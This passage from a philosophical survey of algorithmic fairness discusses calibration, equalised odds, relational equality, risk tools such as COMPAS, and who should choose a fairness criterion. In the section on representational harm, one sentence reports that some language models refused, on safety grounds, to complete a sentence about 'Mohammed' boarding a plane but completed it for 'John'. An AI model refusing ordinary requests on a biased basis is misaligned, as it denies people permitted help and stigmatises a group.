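Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that calibration implies base rate tracking, since under calibration each group's average score equals its base rate. The reverse does not hold. If two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and everyone in the first group scores 5/6 while everyone in the second scores 1/2, the scores are not calibrated because they are too high by 1/6 in both groups. They still satisfy base rate tracking because the difference between the groups' average scores equals the difference between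 their base rates.

Weakening calibration in this way does not remove the conflict with equalised odds. Let f be the average score of people without the trait, and m the average amount by which the scores of people with the trait fall short of 1. A group's average score minus its base rate p is then

f − p(f + m)

The version of equalised odds for scores makes f and m the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the two expressions can then be equal only if f + m is zero, which means perfect prediction. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration in a different way. Their criterion, called Spanning, is compatible with equalised odds outside such trivial cases.

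The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts Eva's claim that groups with different risks must receive different treatment. Airports scan everybody's bags, though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and many people regard this uniform treatment as the essence of fairness. But an airport could estimate different risks for different passengers and still scan every bag, so the objection applies to Eva only if giving someone a score is itself a way of treating them.

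A more serious problem is that averages can hide errors that cancel out. Hu discusses an example from Eva's 2022 paper, in which an insurer scores drivers by their credit rating alone. The four groups of drivers are the same size:

| Drivers | Credit | Accident rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Good | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young | Bad | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old | Good | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old | Bad | 5% | 10% |

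Young and old drivers have the same average accident rate, 3.75 per cent, and the same average score, 7.5 per cent, so the tool satisfies base rate tracking. Eva considers the tool fair to both age groups. Hu replies that an older driver with good credit, who is safer than a young one with the same score, gains nothing from the leniency shown to older drivers with bad credit. Young drivers can complain too, because the tool separates them by credit rating, which is unrelated to their accident risk. The lender who ignored information about group B also satisfies base rate tracking, since the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each group.

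Stewart compares criteria by their ideals, where a criterion's ideal is what an algorithm would look like if it satisfied the criterion for every possible way of dividing up the population. One such division puts each person in a separate group. Base rate tracking then requires the score minus the outcome to be the same number, c, for everyone. A person with the trait has a score of 1 + c, which cannot exceed 1, and a person without it has a score of c, which cannot be below 0. So c is zero, and the ideal algorithm for base rate tracking is right about everybody.

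Calibration has the same ideal, but other criteria have weaker ones. The ideal for equalised odds requires everyone with the trait to receive the same score, and everyone without it to receive the same score, but the two scores could be equal, or people without the trait could score higher. Eva also considers a version of base rate tracking that compares ratios instead of differences. In its ideal, everyone without the trait scores 0 and everyone with it gets the same score, which could be as low as 0.05. A bank that lends only to people who score above 0.6 would then treat good borrowers alike by refusing all of them.

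Stewart does not think a criterion needs an attractive ideal to be a requirement of fairness. Calibration also implies the ratio version, so anyone who accepts calibration must accept a criterion whose ideal is defective. Stewart finds it more plausible to treat ideals as one consideration among several, which gives a reason to prefer Eva's original version to the ratio version.

Stewart and Hu both rely on the fact that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Hu takes this to show that calibration for one pair of groups guarantees little, while Stewart takes it to show that calibration points towards a worthwhile ideal. But that ideal is accuracy. Stewart finds it hard to see how unfairness could remain if assessment were perfect, but it does remain in Binns's example of the racist college.

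### A single criterion for fair procedures

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) argues that a scoring procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable across groups. Positive predictions must be right equally often in each group, and so must negative predictions, which makes the criterion somewhat stronger than predictive parity. Hinsch also rejects Hedden's idea that an algorithm can be fair in itself, arguing that a model is an abstract mathematical object and that questions of fairness arise only when people use it in a social practice.

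Hinsch has two main arguments against using error rates instead. The first is that a false positive rate applies to people who lack the trait, but the decision-maker doesn't yet know who they are. An airline passenger may know that he has no bomb, and so care how often the system flags harmless people. Security staff have to rely on their own information, and Hinsch denies that they must always defer to what passengers know about themselves. The second argument is that unequal error rates may reflect different base rates and not a biased model. Hinsch thinks one can tell which only by looking at the predictive values.

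The argument from ignorance is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows in advance which flags are correct either, and an auditor who compares groups afterwards can calculate both kinds of rate from the same records. The charge of ambiguity also applies to Hinsch's own criterion, as the coin example shows. Heads predictions are right 75 per cent of the time in room A and 60 per cent in room B, although the base rates are equal and nobody has done anything unfair. Predicting heads for four people whose coins have only one chance in eight of landing heads would bring room A down to about 60 per cent, but it would make the predictions worse without making them fairer to anyone.

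Hinsch's criterion, equal predictive value, identifies the unfairness of the lender who ignores information, which calibration misses. Among the applicants the lender refuses, 90 per cent in group A would have defaulted, compared with 50 per cent in group B. The refusals are therefore much less reliable for group B, and the lender fails the test. But equal predictive value also wrongly classifies the coin case as unfair, an error that calibration avoids. This makes it hard to accept either criterion as the whole of procedural fairness.

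A single criterion would prevent what Hinsch calls "fairness shopping", in which companies certify their products by whichever of several equally valid criteria suits them. Hinsch does not conclude that a procedure with equal predictive values is just, because distributive justice also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and that the overall distribution in society be fair. For instance, a lender that relies on credit history may impose too great a burden on young people who have none. A low score for frequent house moves may also harm a poor person more than a well-paid professional.

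Under this division, high error rates among qualified women are not a fault in the procedure if its predictions are equally reliable for both sexes. They still matter to Hinsch because they keep women out of senior management, where people make decisions that affect everyone else. The complaint behind equalised odds therefore still stands, but as a complaint about how society distributes positions, and the company that built the tool may not be responsible for addressing it. Hinsch does not think philosophy can determine how heavy a burden is too heavy, and leaves that question to common sense and a fair political process.

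## Can a criterion express equal standing among citizens?

Hinsch's worry about women's exclusion from senior management is partly about power. Theories of relational equality start from such concerns. They hold that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and that this takes more than distributing goods equally.

The best-known statement of the view is Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). Anderson argues against luck egalitarians, who focus on inequalities that people did not choose, and wants instead to end relationships in which some people dominate or exploit others, or treat them as outcasts.

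People can relate to each other as equals without having equal shares of goods. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, explains that Anderson's theory calls only for access to the basic capabilities people need in three roles. As human beings, they need food, shelter and health care. To take part in the economy, they need an education and a free choice of occupation. As citizens, they need equal political rights and freedom from stigma. The theory does not require that everyone be good at cards, because card-playing does not affect a person's standing. Some people with disabilities need more resources than others to reach the same standing.

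Anderson calls the theory "democratic equality" because it holds that people have enough when they can take part in self-government and social life as equals. Under a kindly dictator, citizens could all have the same income and still fall short of this standard, because they would have no part in governing.

Zhang illustrates the difference with Los Angeles County, which has too few homes for its homeless population and uses an algorithm to decide who gets one. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, so it would satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds. But the people who lost would still have nowhere to live, and relational equality requires the county to end the shortage.

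### Subordination behind equal statistics

In a town where one group owns the businesses and another has cleaned them for generations, the only bank could satisfy statistical parity by lending to the same share of each group. It could still make the cleaners wait at a separate counter until it had served everyone else.

Calibration would not prevent this either. If employers never promote cleaners, cleaners may well default more often, and a calibrated score will reflect this correctly. The bank could also achieve predictive parity by lending only to the few cleaners who are as safe as its other borrowers. Under equalised odds, it would refuse good borrowers from both groups at the same rate, but a refused business owner can borrow from relatives, while a refused cleaner may have to use a loan shark. If the manager can refuse anyone without giving a reason, applicants depend on the manager's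 goodwill even when refusals are spread evenly.

Violating a criterion also does not prove that anyone is subordinate. Hedden's coin-tossing algorithm violates nearly all of the criteria, yet nobody in either room ranks above anybody else.

Zhang describes two ways a system can be unjust even if it is equally accurate for two groups. It can concentrate injustice by making the more harmful kind of error more often about one group. It can also compound injustice when the same error does more damage to people who are already badly off. Equal error rates prevent only the first. A surveillance system can also harm people it never flags, who may avoid certain places because they know it often mistakes members of their group for criminals.

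### A more lenient score for Black defendants

Zhang applies the theory to tools that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again before trial. Detention can last 5 to 200 days and affects all three of Anderson's roles. Jails expose people to assault and disease. Detained defendants may lose their jobs. They also plead guilty almost three times faster than others, and a conviction makes work harder to find. They keep the right to vote but often can't get a registration form or reach a polling place.

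The harm spreads further where many people are already in jail, as in many majority-Black neighbourhoods. Churches and neighbourhood associations lose members, and even residents who have never been in jail are more likely to suffer from mental illness. Zhang concludes that detaining a Black defendant usually does more damage to equal standing than detaining a white one.

Under Zhang's proposal, a court would slightly lower the scores that a tool such as COMPAS gives Black defendants, or raise their threshold for detention. Each jurisdiction would decide by how much. White defendants' scores would stay the same. Zhang would make this change even if the arrest data were free of bias, and accepts that it would make predictions about Black defendants less accurate.

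The threshold formula from the discussion of error rates makes the reasoning clearer. There, a needless detention cost c, a missed reoffender cost 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose that every detention, correct or not, also costs the defendant's community h. Detention is then the better choice only if

p > (c + h)/(c + 1)

With c = 1.5, the threshold is 60 per cent when h is zero and 65 per cent when h is one eighth. A court could therefore use two thresholds and still weigh harms to everyone by the same standard, which is compatible with Long's view.

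The formula also shows how Zhang's proposal differs from a demand for equal error rates. If a court could predict the future perfectly, there would be no errors to equalise, but detention would still harm the community by h. Zhang accepts that the court should then release some Black defendants it knows will commit a minor crime.

Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 per cent would increase crime before trial. It would release people whose risk lies between those figures, and at least 60 of every 100 of them would reoffend. Their victims would often live in the same neighbourhoods as they do. Zhang replies that detention can itself lead to crime. A 2013 study linked even a few days in jail to more offending among low- and moderate-risk defendants, and a 2018 study found more rearrests over two years among people held for at least three days. Zhang adds that most pretrial offences are not violent.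 In Washington, D.C., only 1 per cent of the defendants released before trial committed a violent offence.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for defendants close to the threshold, because the 2013 finding concerns people at lower risk and the Washington figure describes people whom judges were already willing to release. Zhang leaves the trade-off with public safety to local democratic decisions, provided that extra crime does not itself deprive a neighbourhood of basic safety.

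Race may also be the wrong basis for the adjustment. Much of the evidence concerns neighbourhoods with high incarceration rates, and a Black defendant may live in a suburb where hardly anyone is in jail. Zhang allows that the argument might extend to other communities based on their local incarceration rates. The case for using race itself depends more on stigma, since each further detention strengthens the public association of Black people with crime. Davis and Williams go further in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), proposing to replace fairness with repair and redress as the aim of algorithmic ethics.

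### Harm from how a system depicts people

A system can also reinforce a hierarchy without deciding who gets anything. Translation software often turns "She is a doctor" into "He is a doctor" when a user translates the sentence into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back. *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?* (Kong, 2025) uses Kate Crawford's 2017 distinction between allocative harm, which occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harm, which occurs when it depicts or classifies people in ways that reinforce a group's subordination.

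Kong lists four kinds of representational harm: stereotyping a group, demeaning it, erasing it, and treating a social identity as if it were fixed by nature. Airport body scanners are an example of the last kind, because the officer has to choose "male" or "female" and a nonbinary passenger may set off an alarm either way. Koopman's *Data Equals* (2025) makes the related point that the structure of data may already hide or worsen social divisions before any algorithm uses the data.

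An accurate depiction can still do harm. Most chief executives are men, but Kong argues that a model that always depicts them as men helps maintain the expectation that men should hold such positions. Similarly, in the town with the cleaners, the calibrated score's accuracy did not make the hierarchy acceptable.

Engineers often try to solve the problem by applying statistical parity to a model's outputs, for instance by making half of its pictures of lawyers show women. Kong points out that when Google made its Gemini model's images more diverse, the results included an Asian Nazi soldier. Removing offensive content can fail too. Some language models refused on safety grounds to complete "Mohammed got into the plane to…", but when the name was John, they completed the sentence with a trip to Hawaii.

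Kong argues that esteem is a relationship between people and cannot be divided into shares, so respect is not simply another good for a fair system to distribute equally. Besides, the reason for giving everyone equal respect would be that people are moral equals, which is already the relational principle.

Kong nevertheless thinks fairness research also needs distributive equality, and criticises Zhang for relying on relational equality alone. Many cases involve both distributive and relational harm. For example, a group of LGBTQ video makers sued YouTube, alleging that its algorithms had wrongly marked their videos as adult content. They said they lost advertising income, and the label also implied that ordinary gay life was indecent.

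Zhang could answer that lost income matters when it prevents people from living as equals. But a well-paid woman who never sees an advertisement for a better job because of her sex has still lost an opportunity, even though she already has enough to take part in society. Perhaps the system gives women's interests less weight, which would make this a relational harm too. Finding out would require comparing how often qualified women and men see the advertisement, so the statistical criteria remain useful as evidence.

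### Letting the social good decide

The philosopher Michael Walzer connects distribution with standing in another way. He argues that each social good has its own sphere and its own rule of distribution, which comes from what the good means to a community. If health care is for people who need it, the rich should not get more of it because they are rich. Walzer calls such an intrusion of one good into another's sphere tyranny, and he thinks justice requires that a low position in one sphere not undercut a person's position in the others.

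Wielinga uses this theory in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness* to choose among fairness criteria. The example is an algorithm that selects recipients of unemployment benefit for fraud inspections and may flag people without a university education more often. The first step is to ask which goods are at stake, since a flag can distribute suspicion and distress as well as money. Wielinga assumes that the benefit itself should be distributed according to need. Wrongly withholding something a person needs is a serious harm, so Wielinga recommends keeping wrongful flags to a minimum and, as an approximation, equalising the false positive rate across groups.

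These two recommendations can conflict. Suppose the agency can either wrongly flag 5 per cent of honest claimants in each group, or wrongly flag 2 per cent of graduates and 4 per cent of everyone else. The second option is better for both groups, and a rule of need supports it, but only the first satisfies the criterion.

Walzer's theory is more useful for identifying which facts a system should not use. Supporters of risk tools often present them as a replacement for cash bail, under which poor defendants stay in jail because they cannot pay. But according to Zhang, COMPAS uses income and employment. A court that adopts it may therefore stop charging for release but still count a lack of money against a defendant.

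Wielinga acknowledges that race and gender are not social goods, so the theory forbids racial discrimination without giving race a central place. A large and diverse society also probably does not agree on what each good means.

### Treating people as destined to offend

Some objections to risk tools do not depend on comparing groups. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, notes that financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the crimes of relatives can all raise a person's risk score. In Kanaan's interview *Algorithmic injustices* (2024), Dancy cites the British tool OASys, which uses information about whether an offender has been a victim of domestic violence, and COMPAS, which uses information about whether the person's parents separated. Such tools may treat people as predestined to commit crimes because of things they could not influence.

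Dancy argues that punishment should respond to our choices, meaning how we behave when we have options and the knowledge and resources to pursue them. Suppose a parole board holds prisoners for an extra month if their parents separated. The rule might be equally accurate and have equal error rates across races, but each of these prisoners could still object that they could have done nothing to shorten their sentence. No fairness criterion captures this complaint, because treating another group equally badly would not resolve it.

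As a remedy, Dancy proposes limiting the variables that can influence punishment, which requires deciding whether age should be one of them. Nobody chooses their age, but Zhang points out that ignoring it penalises older defendants, who have had more time to accumulate the same number of arrests. Arrests depend on the police as well as on a person's choices. Mayson suggests that we may be unable to measure some risks without racial distortion, and that such risks cannot justify coercion by the state.

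### Can anyone audit equal standing?

Joshua Simons, a political theorist, makes political equality the standard for institutions that use predictive tools, from welfare agencies and police forces to Facebook and Google. In passages that Boston Review (2024) quotes, he argues that every institution in a democracy must protect people against domination and support "the conditions of reciprocity over time". Simons and Frankel (2022), in *A More Equal Future?*, call for radical civil rights reforms on this basis. *Machine Learning and the Meaning of Equal Treatment* (2021) uses an imagined lawsuit against Facebook to argue that interpreting equal treatment as blindness to difference may limit what machine learning can do for equality.

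A sceptic will object that this standard is too vague to audit. A city can write a maximum gap in false positive rates into a contract and reject a tool that exceeds it, but it cannot measure a shortage of reciprocity in the same way. Simons accepts that political equality does not apply in the same way everywhere, because the duties it creates differ between institutions and social groups. Kong also concedes that it may not be possible to strictly quantify representational harms.

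Auditors can still measure some of the causes and effects of unequal standing. Abebe and Kasy (2021), in *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, propose asking how introducing an algorithm changes inequality and who has the power to choose its objective. A state could introduce a risk tool in some courts before others, then compare how many defendants in each group lost their jobs or could not vote. Zhang's argument depends on such effects. For language models, an auditor can submit pairs of sentences that differ only in a name, as in the Mohammed and John example.

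In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas defines domination as living under an agent's uncontrolled power. This definition makes domination easier to investigate, because one can check whether people learn why a system flagged them, whether they can appeal, and how often appeals succeed. Police in New South Wales would have failed such a check. Dancy told Kanaan that the police had used an algorithm to target people, including children as young as ten, for more intensive policing, without consulting the public or publishing the factors behind the predictions. The police withdrew the programme only after an investigation.

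These checks can reveal unequal standing, but passing them does not prove people stand as equals. Few appeals, for example, may mean people are satisfied or that they are afraid to complain. The results also do not combine into a single score, so if a tool reduces detention but makes decisions harder to contest, someone has to judge which matters more. A city cannot simply require a vendor to deliver equal standing, but it can require published variables, written reasons and a working appeal.

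## What do the criteria leave out?

An agency, not an algorithm, provides written reasons and a working appeal. Narayanan thinks fairness, too, is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials who read the scores and the rules they follow. On this view, it is a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair.

### A COMPAS without the disparity

Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be using it to help decide whom to jail for crimes they might commit. Some legal theorists think this practice fails to respect defendants as responsible agents. Defendants of every race would also still find their scores hard to understand or challenge. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Based on the answers, they concluded that no existing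 risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, equal error rates would spread the harm of detention evenly across races but would not justify it.

Fazelpour and Lipton give a simpler case in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. A judge who refuses parole to everyone, regardless of their files, treats all groups alike but wrongs each prisoner who had a good claim to release.

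Hiring software raises a similar problem. Some products score applicants on recorded video answers, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but a tool that scored people at random could pass an audit for statistical parity or equalised odds. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether the scores predict performance at work. When journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested one tool, Retorio, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use such tools mostly to fill shop and call-centre jobs, and seldom to hire the engineers who build them. An audit of one tool cannot detect this unequal burden on lower-paid workers, because its data don't include the better-paid applicants.

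Even accurate statistics about an algorithm may not predict its effects. Narayanan cites Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when courts introduced a risk assessment. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because of the scores. Within a single county, both races saw similar increases in release.

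The Kentucky study also shows that a fairness criterion can describe an institution as well as an algorithm. It found the disparity by comparing how much release increased for each race, which is the kind of comparison statistical parity makes, applied to judges instead of scores. Sometimes the algorithm is at fault. Amazon abandoned a tool for screening résumés because of its gender bias, and Narayanan counts this among the few cases that people could adequately understand as discrimination by an algorithm. The charge of "category error" is therefore too strong. The more lasting objection is that a comparison between groups cannot reveal a wrong done to everybody.

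### One decision at a time

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, traces the conflict between criteria to the habit of analysing one decision in isolation, which Green calls formal algorithmic fairness. A court that follows it can insist on calibration, or trade calibration off against equal error rates, but either way it takes the unequal base rates and the use of jail for granted. If discrimination has left Black defendants at higher risk of offending, a court with perfect predictions would satisfy both criteria and still jail a larger share of them than of other defendants.

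Green proposes an alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness. The first step is to ask whether the inequality reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, reforms can address both the conditions that precede the decision and the consequences that follow it. Better schooling, welfare and housing can reduce crime in disadvantaged communities, and courts can detain fewer people or offer them support. Green asks whether an algorithm would help only after considering these reforms, and a useful algorithm may not involve risk scores. For example, several American states use software to clear old criminal records faster.

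This changes the conditions that make the impossibility theorems matter, though it does not refute them. The conflict can become much less serious before the base rates are equal. In the first worked example, base rates of 50 and 20 per cent led to false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent. Suppose social reforms cut group A's base rate to 30 per cent and the tool keeps the same positive predictive value and true positive rate. By Chouldechova's equation, group A's false positive rate then falls to about 9 per cent, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 points to less than 4.

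A judge, however, can't control schools and has to rule on today's cases. Green replies that each reform is worth making on its own, and that some American jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without any observed rise in reoffending. Budgets can change as well. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that a welfare agency can sometimes do more good by helping more people, even if that leaves less to spend on predicting who needs help most.

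Cases are harder when nobody can lower the stakes. A hospital with one liver and two dying patients cannot make the decision matter less, and expanding the supply of livers may take years. Someone still has to decide which kinds of error should occur at equal rates across groups.

### Aiming at an ideal

Political philosophers distinguish ideal from non-ideal theory. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and judges the real one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theory starts from an actual injustice and asks what causes it and who ought to correct it. Fazelpour and Lipton regard most work on fairness criteria as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a fair outcome, such as equal selection rates, then measure how far a model is from it and adjust the model to reduce the distance.

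Reducing the distance may not reduce the injustice. Lipton and two colleagues studied methods that must select women and men at equal rates without looking at anyone's gender when deciding. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, such a method used applicants' fields of interest as a substitute for gender. It favoured people in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. Women who wanted to study machine learning therefore lost out, although fields like theirs most needed women. The method could also encourage future applicants to stay in the fields where women were already well represented.

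Two violations of statistical parity can have very different histories. In American higher education, Asian students are over-represented relative to white students, and Black students are under-represented. The first gap arose despite discrimination against Asian Americans, whereas discrimination against Black Americans helped cause the second. A college that considers only statistical parity has no reason to respond to the two gaps differently.

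A fairness criterion also doesn't determine who is responsible for remedying a disparity. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in selected neighbourhoods, and white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in one. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan thinks the result perpetuated racial inequality, but asks how much of the country's past injustice Amazon is responsible for remedying, which a more precise measurement of the gap would not answer.

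In *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, Sahlgren (2023) says that before anyone can act on a criterion, it needs a view about which inequalities are unfair, a threshold beyond which a gap is unacceptable, and a rule for cases where it conflicts with another goal. The people it binds must also know that it applies to them and have the data and skills to use it. A bank's credit department, for example, could follow an instruction to keep the true positive rates of women and men within three percentage points of each other, even if doing so reduces accuracy somewhat. The objection therefore applies to an equation alone but not to a policy that contains one, although nearly everything that makes the policy usable comes from outside the equation.

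### Meeting a criterion the wrong way

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, argue that fairness criteria are especially prone to this. Their main example is Hardt and colleagues' method of setting a separate threshold for each group. If that is not enough to satisfy equalised odds, the method gives a group two thresholds. It flags everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and uses a weighted coin toss for each person in between.

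Suppose a test for a deadly disease works better for group A than for group B. Each group has 100 sick people and 900 healthy ones, and the treatment has severe side effects. For a yes-or-no test like this one, the method reverses some of the results at random. The hospital can match group A's error rates to group B's by treating about 66 per cent of the people in group A who test positive, chosen by lot, and about 4 per cent of those who test negative:

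| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people treated | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Healthy people treated | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 |

The hospital now satisfies equalised odds, but thirty more sick people in group A go untreated and nobody in group B is better off. This is called levelling down, and it happens because changing a threshold cannot make a test more informative. If one group's results are worse at every threshold, then to satisfy the criterion the hospital must either find a better test for that group or use the other group's test less well.

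Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds encourages lenders to collect better data. This is a good argument when the decision-maker bears the loss, but in the hospital the patients bear it. Weerts and colleagues add that levelling down may be easier to defend when places are limited, because an interview that one applicant loses goes to another.

Whether an adjustment helps also depends on what caused the gap. A lower cut-off can correct a test that understates one group's ability, as in the SAT example. But suppose a disease produces fewer symptoms in one group, so doctors detect fewer cases there. Equalising treatment rates would then require treating more people in that group without evidence of which of them are sick. Both adjustments would achieve statistical parity, but only the first would reliably reach the people it is meant for.

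The method's use of chance is another problem, because two patients with identical results may receive different treatment. The method also sets no limit on how many people can be affected by this randomness. Weerts and colleagues doubt that this is a proportionate way to reach a target for groups, especially when lives depend on the decision.

### Who counts as comparable?

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to remove much of the conflict between the criteria by comparing Black and white defendants who match in the relevant respects, rather than all Black defendants with all white defendants.

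The bail example, where the court detained defendants with a 75 per cent risk, shows why this might work. The false positive rate was twice as high in group A because more people in that group were at high risk. Now match the groups by taking equal numbers of people at each level of risk:

| Risk of reoffending | Matched people in each group | Of these, would not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 | 300 |
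| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 75% | 240 | 60 |
| Total | 760 | 420 |

The false positive rate is now 60/420, or 14 per cent, in both groups, and 75 per cent of the people detained in each would have reoffended. Equalised odds and predictive parity both hold, because matching has made the base rates equal. But the comparison omits 160 high-risk defendants from group A, and the court still detains the 40 of them who would not have reoffended.

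Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, tried the idea on the COMPAS data. In one test they drew 1,000 pairs, each with a Black and a white defendant of the same sex and age, with the same number of prior convictions and the same charge. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and the gap in positive predictive value from 5 points to 3, so the conflict shrank but did not disappear. They also warn that matching can introduce biases of its own. About half of the people in these pairs had no prior convictions, compared with 29 per cent in the full data, so the result is weaker evidence about defendants with long records.

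A deeper objection comes from Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that sex or race is a trait separate from everything society attaches to it. In their view, many of the supposed effects of being a woman, such as being expected to do certain work, are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. They were writing about causal models, but the point also applies to matching. If an analyst pairs women with men who have the same occupation, hours and family duties, the comparison may exclude much of what makes sex socially important, and with it much of what makes sex discrimination wrong.

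Fazelpour and Lipton cite research finding that unemployment, poverty and time in prison all influence how people classify a person's race. An analyst who matches defendants on their criminal records therefore cannot assume that a defendant's race stays the same whatever the record contains.

This objection is strong against the claim that matching isolates the effect of race, but weaker against using matching only to check whether a tool treats people with the same record differently. Even then, the answer depends on which traits researchers match on. Honenberger and colleagues matched on four, while COMPAS takes in up to 137 facts about a defendant. Anyone who matches on prior convictions has also chosen not to count any inequality that produced them, including heavier policing.

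### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher accepts that no criterion defines fairness but thinks the criteria are useful as evidence of it. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer can wear gloves or steal an innocent person's weapon. Similarly, violating a criterion can be evidence that a system is unfair, and satisfying one can be evidence that it is fair. Further facts may outweigh that evidence or show that it never supported the conclusion.

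One of Fleisher's examples challenges calibration, the criterion that Hedden favours. A city must decide which houses need their lead paint removed. Removal is fairly cheap, and missing a house could poison a child, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score corresponds to a different chance of lead paint depending on the homeowner's race, but nobody has been treated unfairly. A defender of calibration might answer that the city has made a decision, not a prediction. The example at least shows that this difference is harmless when the city would do the same thing for everyone.

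A gap in false positive rates is stronger evidence of unfairness when fair tools rarely have one. Suppose an auditor begins with even odds that a tool is unfair and then finds such a gap. If 90 per cent of unfair tools have the gap but only 10 per cent of fair ones do, the probability that the tool is unfair rises to 90 per cent. But if base rates differ so much between groups that 80 per cent of fair tools have the gap as well, the probability rises only to 53 per cent.

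This account deals best with the objection about enforcement. Fleisher uses the term "news management" for trying to change a fact by altering the evidence for it, which need not work. A court could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but Black defendants would be no better off. The hospital that withholds treatment by lot makes the same mistake. Fazelpour and Lipton call many of these measures useful diagnostics. They hold, as this account implies, that an investigator should find the cause of a gap before trying to close it.

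Fleisher can accommodate Green's argument too. If a calibrated risk score cannot also have equal error rates, this is a sign that base rates differ between groups. Fleisher takes the difference between Black and white Americans to be evidence of past injustice. The conflict between criteria is then a reason to look beyond the courtroom, although the evidence does not show which reform would work.

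The reply to Narayanan only partly succeeds. Fleisher allows the evidence to be about the wider social system as well as the algorithm, and Narayanan also regards the criteria as diagnostics at best. But a hiring tool that scores people at random would pass some audits, and so might a risk tool that courts use to detain everyone unjustly. Fleisher can say that other facts defeat the favourable evidence in such cases, but someone has to look for those facts, and a vendor whose tool has passed an audit has little reason to.

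The dispute about groups is the hardest to treat as a question of evidence. In the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates is 22 points for all defendants and 8 for matched pairs, and both figures are correct. Fleisher says Beigang's matched criteria could be useful evidence in some circumstances, and that what counts as evidence depends on what people already know and value. But people who disagree about whether a criminal record is a fair basis for comparison will also disagree about which figure counts as evidence. More data would not settle that, and a court buying a tool must still decide which gap to measure and how large a gap it will accept.

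## Who should choose the criterion, and by what procedure?

Suppose a county announces that its new bail tool is unbiased, and nobody complains. People have accepted the decision, but it is acceptable only if they have good reason to go along with it. They may not, if "unbiased" means merely that the tool is calibrated. A decision might also be acceptable to people who do not accept it, as when another county holds open hearings and gives sound reasons for its choice of criterion but still faces protests.

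Most of the experimental evidence is about whether people accept decisions. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) reviews research going back to the 1970s, which found that people are more satisfied with a decision when they think the procedure was fair, even if the decision went against them. They care about having a chance to speak and about whether the decision-maker seems willing to consider their needs. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Letting people discuss and change the result made them think it fairer, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining the algorithm's rules had no such effect.

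Wielinga and Buijsman see two possible explanations. People may have valued having a say, or they may have looked at the alternatives and found none better. Finding none better would have given them a reason to accept the division. But if having a say was enough, an organisation could win acceptance by offering controls it expects people not to use. A satisfaction survey would look the same in either case, so high satisfaction does not show that a procedure is good.

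### Why the choice is political

Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues against treating fairness as a technical task, in which engineers take a definition of fairness from elsewhere and build a system that meets it with as little loss of accuracy as possible. This works only if people agree on the definition. The impossibility theorems mean that someone can object to whichever criterion the engineers adopt by appealing to another.

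Each criterion also suits some people better than others. Judges want a high score to be a reliable sign of risk, while defendants want a low chance of being wrongly flagged. Residents may object to any criterion that leads a court to release more people who are dangerous. Better software cannot resolve this disagreement, because these groups would judge the software by different standards.

Wong then appeals to the all-affected principle, which the political scientist Robert Dahl defended as a democratic ideal. It holds that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or indirectly. Choosing a criterion is therefore a political decision, and the technical work comes second. Wong thinks discrimination law cannot replace this decision, because the law changes slowly and algorithms can disadvantage groups it does not protect.

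The argument depends on two assumptions that Wong states. The first is that the disagreement between stakeholders is intractable. The second is that their positions are morally and politically justifiable, or at least that several of the available choices are equally justifiable.

Hedden would reject the assumption of equal justifiability, since he thinks fairness requires only calibration. But the political conclusion holds even if he is right. A court that accepted his view would still have to weigh fairness against public safety, and well-informed people who want fair terms would still disagree with him. Such disagreement is reasonable even if one side is wrong. The assumption causes more trouble when a resident simply wants the court to jail Black defendants more readily. Any fair procedure needs a way to exclude such demands.

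### From rationing health care to setting bail

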